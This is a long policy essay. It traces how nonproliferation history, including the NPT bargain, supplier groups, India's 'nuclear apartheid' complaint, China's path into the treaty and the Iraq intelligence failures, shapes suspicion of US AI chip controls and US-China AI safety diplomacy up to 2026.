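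The evidence does not quite support the common criticism that Iraq proves the United States invents dangers. The 2005 Robb-Silberman commission found no sign that politicians had pressed analysts to change their conclusions, and several foreign intelligence services had also believed that Iraq had the weapons. But the commission had no mandate to examine how policymakers used the intelligence. The Senate Intelligence Committee examined this in 2008 and found that many official statements about weapons reflected what the agencies believed but often left out their disagreements and doubts.

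American officials therefore probably believed most of what they said about the weapons, but expressed far more certainty than the evidence justified. To a government deciding whether to believe the next American warning, it may not matter much whether the last one was a lie or an overconfident error, because either can lead to a war over weapons that do not exist.

The international inspectors proved much more reliable. They had found nothing because there was nothing to find, and ElBaradei had correctly explained the tubes before the war. Someone who remembers Iraq and the Yinhe has good reason to distrust one government's secret evidence, but much less reason to distrust a search involving several countries.

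### The bargain in the nuclear treaty

Complaints about inequality begin with the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons, which took effect in 1970. The treaty defines a "nuclear-weapon State" as a country that exploded a nuclear device before January 1, 1967. Only the United States, the Soviet Union (whose place Russia later took), Britain, France and China qualify. They promise not to help anyone else get nuclear weapons, but the treaty sets no date for giving up their own.

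All other members promise never to acquire nuclear weapons and let the IAEA check that they are not diverting nuclear material. In return they get two commitments. Article IV recognizes an "inalienable right" to use nuclear energy for peaceful purposes and commits members to sharing equipment and knowledge as fully as possible. Article VI requires every member to negotiate in good faith on ending the nuclear arms race and on disarmament.

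Article IV is difficult to apply because the same machines can make fuel for a power station or material for a bomb. Of every 1,000 atoms in natural uranium, about 7 are uranium-235, the kind that splits easily. Most power reactors need fuel that is about 4 percent uranium-235, so an enrichment plant must remove some 825 of the other atoms, leaving 7 in 175. Bomb material is usually about 90 percent uranium-235, or roughly 7 in 8, which means removing only another 167 atoms. A country that makes its own reactor fuel has already done most of the enrichment needed for bomb material.

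The United States has often tried to stop countries without uranium enrichment technology from acquiring it. Iran, a member of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, defends its enrichment program by citing Article IV. Under the treaty, the right to peaceful nuclear technology must be consistent with the promise not to seek nuclear weapons, but the text does not specify whether that right includes enrichment.

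The argument over Article VI is simpler. In 1996 the International Court of Justice advised unanimously that countries must conclude negotiations on nuclear disarmament, not just pursue them. The number of nuclear warheads worldwide has fallen from about 70,000 in the mid-1980s to about 12,000, mostly because Washington and Moscow dismantled many of theirs. But all five recognized nuclear states still have nuclear weapons, and China is adding to its arsenal, which one estimate puts at 620 warheads.

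Members normally review the treaty every five years. The conference that ended on May 22, 2026 was the third in a row to finish without an agreed document, according to the United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks*. At least one of the five recognized nuclear states helped prevent agreement each time. Arms Control Today's *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* reports, citing diplomats, that the United States insisted on wording that faulted Iran and that Iran refused to accept it. Russia objected in 2022 to references to its occupation of a Ukrainian nuclear power plant, and the United States blocked agreement in 2015.

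Disarmament was only one of several causes of those failures. But Inter Press Service reported that the final draft in 2026 had already weakened the wording on the nuclear states' obligations, and Chatham House's *Global cooperation on nuclear disarmament looks even further away* (2026) partly blames the five states for refusing to discuss disarmament seriously. The Arms Control Association's *States Reaffirm Importance of Nonproliferation Treaty, But U.S.-Iran Dispute Blocks Consensus Outcome* (2026) accuses them of "intransigence". Six months later, Khotcholava's *The fault lines that persist six months on* (2026) still found divisions over disarmament, nonproliferation and peaceful uses, the three main parts of the bargain.

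### How supplier groups decide who may buy

A right to peaceful technology is of limited use to a country that cannot find a seller. Groups of supplier countries agree on which goods are sensitive and when to refuse a sale. None of the main groups is based on a treaty, and countries outside them have no vote.

The first dispute was over the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls, or CoCom, which began work in 1950. The United States and its allies used it to withhold weapons, nuclear goods and advanced industrial equipment from the Soviet bloc and China. For much of the 1950s, its restrictions on China were stricter than those on the Soviet Union. Washington relaxed the restrictions on China in the 1980s, when it saw the country as a useful counterweight to Moscow. The equipment was still just as useful to an army, so Chinese officials had good reason to conclude that the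 rules depended on politics as well as danger.

| Group | Period | What it covers | China | India |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoCom | 1950–1994 | Exports to communist countries | A target | Outside |
| Nuclear Suppliers Group | Since 1975 | Nuclear material and equipment | Joined in 2004 | Outside, but exempt from a key rule since 2008 |
| Missile Technology Control Regime | Since 1987 | Missiles, drones and their parts | Outside, but has promised to follow its main guidelines | Joined in 2016 |
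| Wassenaar Arrangement | Since 1996 | Conventional arms and related dual-use goods | Outside | Joined in 2017 |

The Wassenaar Arrangement took over much of CoCom's list after the Cold War. It has no official target, and Russia is a member. Each member makes its own decisions about sales, whereas under CoCom one member could veto another's.

Suppose an engineering college in a country outside the Nuclear Suppliers Group wants to buy a German machine tool precise enough to make centrifuge parts. The manufacturer applies for a German export license. Because the tool is on the group's control list, officials consider the college, its plans for the tool and its country's record. If they refuse, they notify the other members, and the group's guidelines ask those members to consult Germany before approving a similar sale to the college. Neither the college nor its government takes part in these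 decisions, and the group offers them no appeal.

The arrangement makes sense, because Germany's refusal of a sale would achieve nothing if Japan made the same sale the next week. Article III of the treaty also forbids members to export nuclear material and certain equipment to non-nuclear states without international safeguards. But the suppliers decided for themselves to go further than Article III, and many of their customers had joined the treaty expecting more technology in return.

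### India and "nuclear apartheid"

Supplier countries formed the Nuclear Suppliers Group in response to India's first nuclear test in May 1974. India described the test as peaceful. The plutonium came from a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes, with heavy water from the United States. India had not violated the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which it had refused to sign, but suppliers realized that civilian nuclear exports could be used to make a nuclear explosive.

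In 1978 Congress passed a law requiring most foreign buyers of American nuclear fuel to open all their nuclear facilities to inspection. India refused, and the United States stopped supplying fuel to the Tarapur power station, which it had promised to do in 1963. American officials argued that India's 1974 nuclear test had changed the situation. Many Indians concluded that the United States would honor a contract only until Congress changed its mind.

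In the mid-1980s India tried to buy a Cray supercomputer from the United States. US officials feared it could help design nuclear weapons and missiles. After long negotiations they approved the sale of a weaker model for forecasting the monsoon, with controls on its use. In 1988 India founded its own supercomputing center, which introduced the PARAM 8000 in 1991.

PARAM linked many processors that India had bought from abroad. The engineers had found a way around the ban on one kind of machine, but they still needed foreign chips. So the story, which Indians often tell to show that technology denial fails, only partly supports that conclusion.

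In 1991 India's space agency agreed to buy cryogenic engines from the Soviet space company Glavkosmos, along with the technology to make them. These engines burn liquid hydrogen and are good for lifting heavy satellites. In 1992 the United States imposed sanctions on both organizations, saying that the deal violated the Missile Technology Control Regime. Russia gave way the following year and agreed to sell India finished engines but not the technology. India did not successfully fly its own cryogenic engine until 2014.

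Indian scientists objected that cryogenic engines make poor weapons. Liquid hydrogen boils at about minus 253 degrees Celsius, so a crew has to fuel the rocket shortly before launch, whereas an army wants missiles it can fire at once. According to Indian accounts, American and French companies had earlier offered similar engines at much higher prices, which suggested a commercial motive for the American opposition. The scientists were right about the engine, but Washington had reason to worry about the space program, because the Agni missile, which India first tested in 1989, used a first stage from a civilian satellite launcher.

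India tested nuclear weapons again in May 1998. That autumn Jaswant Singh, a senior adviser to the prime minister and soon to be foreign minister, defended the tests in "Against Nuclear Apartheid", an article in the American magazine Foreign Affairs. He argued that the nuclear powers relied on the bomb for their own security while telling other countries that they did not need it, and that the indefinite extension of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1995 had made this division permanent. India had asked for worldwide disarmament for decades without success, and its neighbors included a nuclear-armed China and a Pakistan that had received Chinese help. Singh concluded that either everyone should disarm or all countries should have an equal right to security.

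Singh's complaint is almost entirely about a double standard, since he did not deny that nuclear weapons are dangerous. It is strongest on the cutoff date, because nothing about January 1967 explains why a French bomb is safer than an Indian one. But the comparison with apartheid is poor, because black South Africans could not opt out of apartheid, whereas India was free to stay out of the treaty and did. Equality would also be dangerous if countries achieved it by arming themselves. Pakistan, for example, tested its own weapons within weeks of India's tests.

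The United States sanctioned India and restricted exports to many Indian companies and laboratories, then lifted most of these measures in 2001. In 2005 President George W. Bush offered India civilian nuclear cooperation. His administration wanted a closer partnership with India, partly to balance China. India agreed to separate its civilian nuclear facilities from its military ones, accept international inspection of 14 of its 22 reactors and continue its voluntary halt to testing.

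On September 6, 2008, the Nuclear Suppliers Group exempted India from its rule that buyers other than the five recognized nuclear-weapon states must accept inspection of all their nuclear facilities. India could now import reactors and fuel without joining the Non-Proliferation Treaty or giving up its weapons. International inspectors had visited a few Indian reactors, including those at Tarapur, since the 1970s. The deal extended inspections to more reactors, which was a gain for nonproliferation. But India, which had complained of unequal rules for decades, now benefited from one. Members of the treaty had given up nuclear weapons to get the same access, and Pakistan asked for a similar exemption and did not get one.

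### China's path from denouncing the treaty to joining it

In 1957 the Soviet Union agreed to help China build a nuclear bomb. In June 1959 it refused to hand over a promised sample weapon, saying that doing so could disrupt its talks with the United States and Britain on banning nuclear tests. China continued alone and code-named its first bomb 596, after the year and month of the refusal. Chinese leaders thus first encountered arms control as a reason another country gave for withholding technology from them.

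In 1963, the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed a treaty that banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere. Washington and Moscow had already carried out hundreds of these tests, and China had not yet carried out any. The Chinese government angrily called the treaty a fraud. It tested its first bomb in October 1964, promised never to be the first to use nuclear weapons, and proposed a world conference to abolish them.

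China denounced the 1968 nuclear nonproliferation treaty as an American and Soviet plot to preserve a monopoly. It had taken no part in the negotiations, and the government in Taipei still held China's seat at the United Nations. This was an odd version of the exclusion charge, because China had tested a nuclear weapon early enough to count as one of the treaty's five recognized nuclear states, a privilege the treaty denied to India.

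China's policy changed gradually as its leaders opened the economy and looked for foreign reactors. In 1984 China joined the IAEA and said that it did not favor the spread of nuclear weapons or help other countries develop them. It kept calling the Non-Proliferation Treaty discriminatory until August 1991, when it announced that it would join. France had announced the same decision two months earlier, which left China as the only one of the five recognized nuclear powers that had not agreed to join. China was also trying to repair its reputation after the killing of protesters around Tiananmen Square in 1989. It joined the treaty in March 1992.

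In *Reluctant Restraint* (2007), a history of China's nonproliferation policy, the political scientist Evan Medeiros attributes China's later commitments in large part to American pressure and incentives. Chinese officials also came to see benefits for China, such as access to technology and a reputation as a responsible power. China gave up less than most members did by joining the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, because it could keep its nuclear weapons. Its decision to join is therefore weak evidence that it had come to think the rules were fair.

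China accepted the Chemical Weapons Convention more easily, signing it in January 1993, several months before the Yinhe sailed. The convention bans chemical weapons for every member, with no privileged group. In *The Chemical Weapons Convention* (2025), China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs praises it for completely banning a whole category of weapons under strict verification. China protested against the search of the Yinhe but later accepted inspections at home under rules that applied to all members. International inspectors have carried out more than 300 inspections in China, according to NTI's *China Chemical Overview*.

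### Accusations that proved correct

China was justified in complaining about the Yinhe, but it was misleading to compare that case with the missiles for Pakistan. The United States kept gathering evidence of Chinese help for Pakistan's missile program and formally confirmed its finding in November 2000. China then promised not to help any country develop missiles able to carry nuclear weapons.

The nuclear evidence is even clearer. In the mid-1990s, a Chinese state company sold about 5,000 ring magnets, a centrifuge part, to Pakistan's main enrichment laboratory. After American protests, China promised in 1996 not to assist nuclear facilities closed to international inspectors. In 1997 Washington also sanctioned Chinese companies and individuals for helping Iran's chemical weapons program, which it had wrongly suspected the Yinhe of supplying.

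Intelligence about another ship proved correct. In October 2003 American and British intelligence traced a cargo for Libya to the BBC China, a German-owned ship. Its owners diverted it to Italy at Germany's request, and officials found thousands of centrifuge parts in its containers. Two months later Libya gave up its secret nuclear program. The papers it surrendered included a bomb design with Chinese text, which Libya had apparently obtained through the Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan. Few people remember the BBC China, perhaps because the accusation was right and the owners cooperated. The better-known Yinhe case makes American intelligence look less reliable than it was.

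The IAEA (2003) told the Security Council that Iraq had made significant progress toward nuclear weapons before April 1991, but that no nuclear disarmament issues remained unresolved by December 1998. Inspectors and sanctions had ended a real danger, and American intelligence then failed to recognize that they had succeeded.

China has also benefited directly from American nonproliferation efforts. The United States twice pressed Taiwan to end its secret nuclear weapons program, once in the 1970s and again in 1988 after a senior Taiwanese nuclear engineer told the CIA about it. Washington also pressed South Korea to give up its nuclear weapons program in the 1970s. If the United States had cared only about containing China, it might have welcomed a nuclear-armed Taiwan.

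### Why most countries joined anyway

Only India, Pakistan, Israel and South Sudan have never joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, and North Korea announced in 2003 that it was leaving. *No Consensus, Again* (Bandarra, 2026) calls it one of the most widely adhered-to security treaties and says it has been central to preventing proliferation, but acknowledges that disarmament has been much harder to achieve. President Kennedy worried in 1963 that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s, but nine have them today. American alliances also helped limit the spread, because countries such as Japan and West Germany could rely on American protection.

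A country can resent an unequal treaty and still be safer with it. If Argentina had built a bomb, Brazil would probably have wanted one too, and both would have spent heavily and ended up in more danger. Each could join the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty without believing that the five recognized nuclear states deserved their position, because in return for giving up the option of a bomb it gained some assurance about its neighbor.

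The treaty originally ran for only 25 years, so its members could reconsider it in 1995. They extended it indefinitely without a vote. The United States had lobbied hard for this, but several developing countries preferred a series of fixed terms, which would have let them demand progress on disarmament before each renewal. To win their consent, the conference also adopted disarmament goals, a stronger review process and a resolution calling for a Middle East free of nuclear weapons and other weapons of mass destruction. Many of these countries feel cheated by the slow progress since then, though almost none has withdrawn from the treaty.

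Some of the treaty's former critics joined late. South Africa built six nuclear bombs, dismantled them and became a member in 1991. Argentina followed in 1995. Brazil, whose diplomats had complained for years that the treaty froze the global distribution of power, joined in September 1998, four months after India's nuclear tests.

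## How far suspicion about AI draws on the nonproliferation record

A government that remembers the Yinhe incident or the Iraq war has reason to doubt the next American warning. But critics of American AI policy could have based the charge of containment on the chip controls alone. The examples they cite are some evidence of where the charge came from.

### Who brings up the history

When Colin Powell presented evidence against Iraq in his 2003 speech, he held up a small vial to show how little anthrax it takes to do harm. Chinese diplomats and internet users have a well-known joke that it contained washing powder (洗衣粉). In March 2021 the foreign ministry spokesperson Hua Chunying brought up the powder while rejecting American accusations about Xinjiang.

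Officials seem to use the same line about AI only rarely, though they easily could. China's two long papers for the United Nations on technology restrictions mention neither Iraq nor the Yinhe. When Global Times called American talk of a Chinese AI threat "recycled", it cited electric cars and batteries as the precedents. Social media and Chinese arms control journals may contain more comparisons with Iraq than official papers do.

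The comparison also fits AI badly. In both cases American officials wrongly accused someone of hiding something, and inspectors could check. The warning that AI could escape human control is not an accusation against any country, and Chinese officials issue it themselves. Iraq would be a better precedent for doubting the American claim that Moonshot secretly copied American models.

Jaswant Singh's phrase "nuclear apartheid" would have suited the January 2025 tier rule, but Indian officials said only that they were evaluating it.

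People who want restrictions on AI bring up nuclear weapons more readily than Chinese critics do. OpenAI's leaders wrote in May 2023 that superintelligence would probably need "something like an IAEA", and Dario Amodei has compared selling chips to China with selling nuclear weapons to North Korea. Chinese critics more often talk about the Cold War. Those who do cite nonproliferation history are mostly diplomats at the United Nations, and they cite the supplier groups.

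### China's resolutions on peaceful uses

Since 2021 China has submitted four resolutions to the General Assembly on the peaceful use of technology. The first, *Promoting international cooperation on peaceful uses in the context of international security* (2021), passed by 78 votes to 53, with 32 abstentions. It had little to do with AI. Kristin Huang reported in the South China Morning Post that China's representative complained of "abuse" of export controls, and an observer contrasted the resolution with AUKUS, the agreement to help Australia acquire nuclear submarines.

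In the 2024 version of the resolution, the UN General Assembly recognizes an "inalienable right of all States" to the fullest possible exchange of equipment, materials and information for peaceful purposes. It objects to "undue and increasing restrictions" on exports, especially to developing countries, and to attempts to impose them through nonproliferation arrangements. It also reaffirms that the spread of nuclear, chemical and biological weapons threatens international peace, so a country that votes for the resolution is not claiming that the danger is invented.

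The words "inalienable right" come from Article IV of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which covers only nuclear energy. The treaties on biological and chemical weapons have similar articles for their own fields. SIPRI (2024), a peace research institute in Stockholm, points out that none of the three treaties obliges a member to hand over technology. None of them covers computer chips. The General Assembly turned these promises about particular fields into a general right. Countries without nuclear weapons received the nuclear promise in return for giving up the bomb, but no country gave up anything comparable for a right to chips. The vote also did not create a legal right, because General Assembly resolutions of this kind are recommendations.

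Chinese diplomats connect nonproliferation controls to AI, which the 2024 text does not mention. In *China's Views and Recommendations on Promoting International Cooperation on Peaceful Uses* (2022), China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs listed AI and semiconductors among the fields in which "certain countries" block normal technology transfer. It accused those countries of suppressing foreign governments and companies "under the pretext of non-proliferation, national security, human rights and values", and of trying to turn the supplier groups into a new CoCom, the Cold War export control committee. It added that the Non-Aligned Movement had protested against undue restrictions at every summit since 1998.

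The ministry published this in April 2022, six months before the first broad rule on AI chips and seven months before ChatGPT, so its complaint about technology denial predates the current dispute. The complaint is also the closest official China comes to the pretext charge, but the danger at issue is that customers will build weapons, not what AI itself might do.

Chinese diplomats have since linked AI more closely to the resolutions. In *Statement by H.E. Ambassador SHEN Jian at the Thematic Debate*, Shen (2025) promoted China's AI governance plans and, a few paragraphs later, asked "relevant countries" to lift undue export controls. In October 2026 Sun Xiaobo, who heads the foreign ministry's arms control department, called the peaceful use of science and technology an inalienable right under international law, according to China Daily's *China urges stronger arms control cooperation*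 (2026). Sun also called the Non-Proliferation Treaty a cornerstone of the international system, although China, which now borrows the treaty's language, once denounced it as a plot.

The fourth resolution passed the General Assembly's disarmament committee at the end of October 2026, Yicai reported, and the full Assembly on December 4, Beijing time. Guo Jiakun, the foreign ministry spokesperson, began his comments by citing AI's rapid development and the widening technological gap between rich and poor countries. He said the large vote in favor showed that abusing export controls and building a "technology iron curtain" (科技铁幕) were unpopular, according to Xinhua.

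### How countries voted, and why

Support grew from 78 votes in 2021 to 94 in 2022 and 105 in 2024, by SIPRI's count. Fifteen countries switched to voting yes in 2024. Two of them, Liberia and Nauru, had voted no in 2022, and seven, including Brazil and Colombia, had abstained. The other six had not voted, so part of the growth came from better attendance. Four earlier supporters abstained or did not vote in 2024.

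Many governments regard the resolutions as an attempt to discredit American controls on chips and other technology. SIPRI's researchers think China also drew on older grievances about the supplier groups, and perhaps even more about national export controls and sanctions. A government that resents American financial sanctions can vote yes without having any opinion on AI. The 105 votes show wide resentment of restrictions on technology, but not that 105 governments think the West invented the dangers of AI.

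India has abstained in each of these votes. If memories of technology denial determined how countries voted, it should have been among the strongest supporters. India now belongs to several supplier groups and may not want to attack rules it helps to make. But membership does not determine how countries vote either, since South Africa, a member of the Nuclear Suppliers Group, has always voted yes.

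Brazil and Argentina are a useful comparison because both held out against the Non-Proliferation Treaty until the 1990s. Both abstained on the 2022 resolution. In 2024 Argentina voted no and Brazil voted yes, even though Brazil had just chaired two of the supplier groups. Between the two votes, Brazil's presidency passed to Lula, who wants a larger voice for developing countries, and Argentina's to Javier Milei, who sides closely with Washington. Their nuclear past had not changed, so current politics better explains the shift in their votes.

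Western governments answer that the supplier groups benefit everyone by publishing control lists and guidelines, and that countries with export controls tend to trade more in advanced goods. The trade pattern is weak evidence that controls bring benefits, because a country with a large technology industry has more reason to adopt controls.

In its *Working Paper on UNGA Resolution "Promoting International Cooperation on Peaceful Uses"* (2024), China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs responds to the claim that export controls affect less than one percent of world trade by saying that this one percent consists of the most advanced equipment, which poor countries need in order to catch up. That is a fair reply, since AI chips could be a tiny share of a country's imports and still determine whether it can train a large model. The ministry also says, without giving figures, that most of the export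 license applications that are refused come from developing countries. SIPRI notes that sanctions often hinder technology transfer more than export controls do.

In the same paper, the ministry accepts that states have the right to control dual-use goods when necessary. The Assembly adopted the third resolution on December 2, 2024, the day the United States announced new chip controls. The next day, China used that right to ban exports of gallium and germanium to the United States.

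A vote on AI itself drew less support. In November 2026 another General Assembly committee approved a draft on the UN's role in discussing civilian AI, over American and European objections. The vote was 79 to 57, with 47 abstentions, according to EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026). The dispute was over the UN's role, which is closer to the charge of exclusion than to a claim that anyone made up the danger.

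### Chip controls under weapons law

Chinese diplomats can treat chips and weapons technology as one subject partly because American law does. Cremean (2026), in *AI Export Controls*, explains that the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 authorizes controls on dual-use technologies such as commercial AI, which can improve weapons systems. The act lists stopping the spread of weapons of mass destruction among the purposes of export controls. It also contains the clause on American leadership that the Bureau of Industry and Security quoted in its tier rule. The bureau can therefore pursue both nonproliferation and a technological lead under one law, and a foreign buyer may not be able to tell which goal led to a refusal.

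The bureau also reused legal tools from nonproliferation policy. American citizens already needed a license to support foreign programs for weapons of mass destruction. In October 2022 the bureau applied this rule to help for advanced chip plants in China, on the ground that such help could end up supporting those weapons. "Catch-all" controls, which China's foreign ministry accuses certain countries of abusing, also come from nonproliferation policy. They require a license even for unlisted goods if the exporter knows that the buyer will use them for a forbidden purpose. Many governments adopted them after companies sold Iraq ordinary industrial equipment for its weapons programs.

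This continuity is a reason for suspicion but not proof of a pretext, because a government that discovers a new danger will usually start with the laws it has. Catch-all controls are also hard to avoid, because no list can include every pump or computer that a weapons program might buy. The better objection is that Washington wrote the AI chip rules alone, whereas supplier groups' lists are agreed among several countries.

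Chinese readers could also take the title of the tier rule, the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, to mean a framework on AI proliferation. A Chinese research institute's translation, published in May 2025, correctly rendered "diffusion" as 扩散 (*kuosan*), which also means "proliferation" and appears in the Chinese name of the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Chinese speakers also use the word for the spread of a virus or a smell, so not every reader would think of nuclear weapons.

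### Proposals for AI nonproliferation

Some Western writers deliberately borrow the term "nonproliferation" from nuclear policy. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, makes nonproliferation one of three parts of its plan, along with deterrence and competitiveness. The aim is to keep AI that could help someone build weapons away from terrorists and other rogue actors. Governments would track AI chips somewhat as they track bomb material, protect model weights from theft, and see that developers build in safeguards. The paper argues that Beijing shares this interest, just as Washington and Moscow both wanted to stop the spread of nuclear weapons.

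The nuclear analogy fits chips better than models. Chips, like enriched uranium, are physical objects that few factories can make, so inspectors can count them. A model is a file, which a thief can copy without removing the original. Most users of chips and models also have harmless purposes. *Artificial intelligence proliferation, 1st Committee Side event* (2025) announced a meeting that UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, devoted to what proliferation means for such a general-purpose technology.

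An AI nonproliferation plan that offered other countries nothing in return would also be politically difficult, because it would repeat the inequality that India complained about and lack the bargain that persuaded most countries to join the nuclear treaty.

The AI Frontiers study of media coverage found that Chinese commentators paid the proposal little attention. Chinese specialists do not reject nonproliferation as such, since the founders of the China AI Safety and Development Association want to curb the "proliferation" of dangerous models.

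A Chinese open-source research institute takes a similar position in a paper summarized in China Policy's *World AI Cooperation Organisation established in Shanghai* (2026). The institute accuses the United States of using export controls to consolidate its dominance, but thinks the two sides could jointly govern models that might help someone make biological weapons. It also complains about American controls on the weights of the largest models, which Washington had stopped enforcing more than a year earlier, so a rule can apparently still cause suspicion after it is withdrawn.

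### Huawei, ZTE and other explanations

The treatment of two Chinese telecom companies is a more recent source of distrust than the Yinhe. In 2017 ZTE pleaded guilty to illegally sending American equipment to Iran. When the Commerce Department found in 2018 that ZTE had lied about disciplining the employees responsible, it cut the company off from American parts, and ZTE soon stopped its main operations. President Trump then said that too many Chinese jobs were at stake, and the department lifted the ban in return for a $1 billion fine and new management.

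In December 2018 Canadian police arrested Huawei's finance chief, Meng Wanzhou, at Washington's request, on charges of misleading a bank about business in Iran. Trump said he might intervene in the case if that helped him get a trade deal. The United States put Huawei on its trade blacklist in 2019 and in 2020 stopped foreign factories from using American technology to make Huawei's chips.

The ZTE and Huawei cases both began with sanctions on Iran, which Washington imposed partly over its nuclear program, so they are partly connected to nonproliferation. ZTE had broken the law, but Chinese officials watched an American president use legal cases as leverage in negotiations, and learned how quickly a large company could fail without American parts. The dispute extended to AI in May 2025, when Washington warned companies against using Huawei's AI chips and Beijing called the warning bullying,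 as Deutsche Welle reported.

Chinese writing on export controls also tends to cite recent measures. In a 2024 article in a Chinese science policy journal, Han Wenyan and Xiong Yonglan describe American policy as all-round containment (全方位遏制) of Chinese technology. They cite blacklists, unilateral sanctions, the 2022 semiconductor controls and American pressure on the Netherlands in their summary and introduction. A reader could reach the same conclusion from these measures without knowing about the Yinhe.

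American statements about commerce give critics more material. *The Trump Administration May Be About to Repeal the AI Diffusion Rule* (Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy, 2025) describes the tier rule as an attempt to balance control of technology with promotion of American products and leverage for deals with other countries. Anthropic's *Comment on the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) called the rule "essential to winning strategic competition with China". When supporters describe the policy this way, Beijing can explain its distrust without citing the Iraq war.

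Colonial history probably matters more in Africa than the supplier groups do, because few African countries have tried to buy the goods those groups control. In *Algorithmic Colonization of Africa* (2020), the cognitive scientist Abeba Birhane compares Western technology companies' power over African data and infrastructure to colonial rule. Her complaint is mainly about foreign companies' power, so it would remain if Washington abolished its chip controls, and it could also apply to Chinese companies.

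### Memory, recent policy and borrowed language

The complaint about supplier groups is the oldest part of today's suspicion. Developing countries have made it at the United Nations for decades, and China's diplomats can use it to win votes from countries with no stake in the chip dispute. People still remember the history behind it, though arms control specialists probably remember it best.

Most of the suspicion about AI itself appears to come from American policy since 2018, especially the chip controls. Arcesati saw Chinese pessimism spread after those controls. By then, Chinese diplomats had been citing the Yinhe incident for almost thirty years, but China had still joined new arms control agreements, and it signed the Bletchley Declaration in 2023. The older history may still have made Chinese officials quicker to assume the worst when the controls arrived.

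Other parts of the suspicion only borrow older language. Calling access to chips an "inalienable right" gives the claim some of the authority of a nuclear treaty that does not cover chips, and calling a licensing dispute an "iron curtain" makes it sound like the division of Europe. This borrowing is weak evidence that anyone's distrust began in the Cold War, though the complaints may still be sincere.

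India is the hardest case to judge because its officials could be acting on a memory without citing it. When Indian officials asked in June 2026 for an assurance that access to American AI models would not be cut off, some may have been thinking of the American nuclear fuel cutoff at Tarapur. But Washington had suspended foreign access to Anthropic's newest models earlier that month, which gave them reason to ask even if they knew nothing about Tarapur.

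## How suspicion affects the AI restrictions states will accept

In September 2026 Lizzi Lee asked what cooperation on AI safety would look like while the United States was restricting China's access to computing power. Two months later the two governments partly answered her question. Within a few days, Washington tightened its rules on rented computing, Beijing denounced the change, and Presidents Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen. According to the Americans, the two presidents agreed there that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI.

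The chip controls do not prevent every agreement, but either army gives up little by making a promise about human control. Governments have made far less progress on measures that would slow developers down or let foreigners inspect their computers. Fear of containment may explain the difference, but so may ordinary reluctance to give anything up.

### What China has signed since 2023

China signed the Bletchley Declaration on November 1, 2023, two weeks after Washington extended its chip controls. The next day the United States, Britain and a small group of mostly allied governments agreed with leading AI companies that governments should help test new models before release. China was not in that group. British officials had said beforehand that some sessions might not be suitable for it, so its absence was due to exclusion at least as much as refusal. In Seoul the following May, China attended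 but did not sign a commitment by 27 countries and the European Union to work out when the risks of a frontier model become severe.

The same month, American and Chinese officials met in Geneva for their first government talks on the risks of AI. The Chinese delegation protested American restrictions on Chinese AI, and the two governments announced no second round while President Biden was in office. This is the most direct evidence that the restrictions get in the way of safety talks, although China still attended.

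China's choices on military AI are harder to interpret. At a summit in Seoul in September 2024, about 60 countries, including the United States, endorsed a nonbinding "Blueprint for Action" stating that humans remain responsible for what military AI does. China did not endorse it, though it had endorsed a shorter text the year before. In November 2024, Xi and Biden met in Lima and affirmed that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons.

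Distrust of Washington can't explain why China agreed to the Lima statement but rejected the blueprint, because Washington supported both. The Lima statement was narrower, and China gave up little by agreeing to it. It also put China on an equal footing with the United States, whereas China would have been one of sixty signatories to the blueprint. Countries that don't fear containment refuse such rules too. At the next military AI summit, in Spain in February 2026, only 35 of the 85 countries present endorsed the final text, and this time the United States stayed out along with China.

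### The incident channel and the Shenzhen meeting

Trump and Xi went further when they met in Washington in September 2026, setting up a dialogue on AI and agreeing on a channel for reporting incidents to each other. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' announcements, which are almost identical except that the White House writes "super intelligence" where Beijing writes "AI". The leaders also agreed to sign a memorandum on communication between their armed forces in a crisis, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026).

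China's commerce ministry said in Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) that China and the United States had just held their first exchange on AI as part of their trade talks. Trade negotiators can discuss chips and safety together, which might help if a deal ever has to cover both. But this also risks making safety another item to bargain over, alongside coal and soybeans.

Under Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent's idea for a U.S.-China alert channel, each government would warn the other about serious incidents involving its own AI models. As of mid-November, neither had said who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

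Suspicion could easily spoil such an arrangement. If a Chinese company's AI agents broke into hospital computers in several countries, an official in Beijing who reported it could help the hospitals get warned sooner, but would also give Washington an argument for tighter chip controls. American officials would face the same choice, since Global Times has already used incidents that Anthropic disclosed as evidence against the American approach. Without giving up any computing power, the two governments could reduce the problem by promising to keep alerts confidential and not to use them as grounds for sanctions.

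Bessent described the Shenzhen agreement in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters report, saying that AI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions". The Chinese account, published by Xinhua and reprinted in Xiong's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), is vaguer. In it, Xi asks both countries to guard against the security risks of AI and keep it under human control, and Trump asks for more cooperation on "super intelligence". Udinmwen points out in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) that neither side has explained how the agreement would work. In a joint declaration the same day, Xi, Trump and Vladimir Putin promised talks on nuclear risks but did not mention AI. The evidence for the military agreement therefore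 comes mainly from one American official.

Ng (2026) reported in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* that the leaders left their disputes over chips and export controls unresolved. Bessent said competition would not affect the military agreement. He also said that American laboratories had to keep their lead because it was the best defense against "dangerous" Chinese models. Washington's answer to Lee's question so far is to cooperate with China where each country would want the same safeguard anyway, and to compete over everything else.

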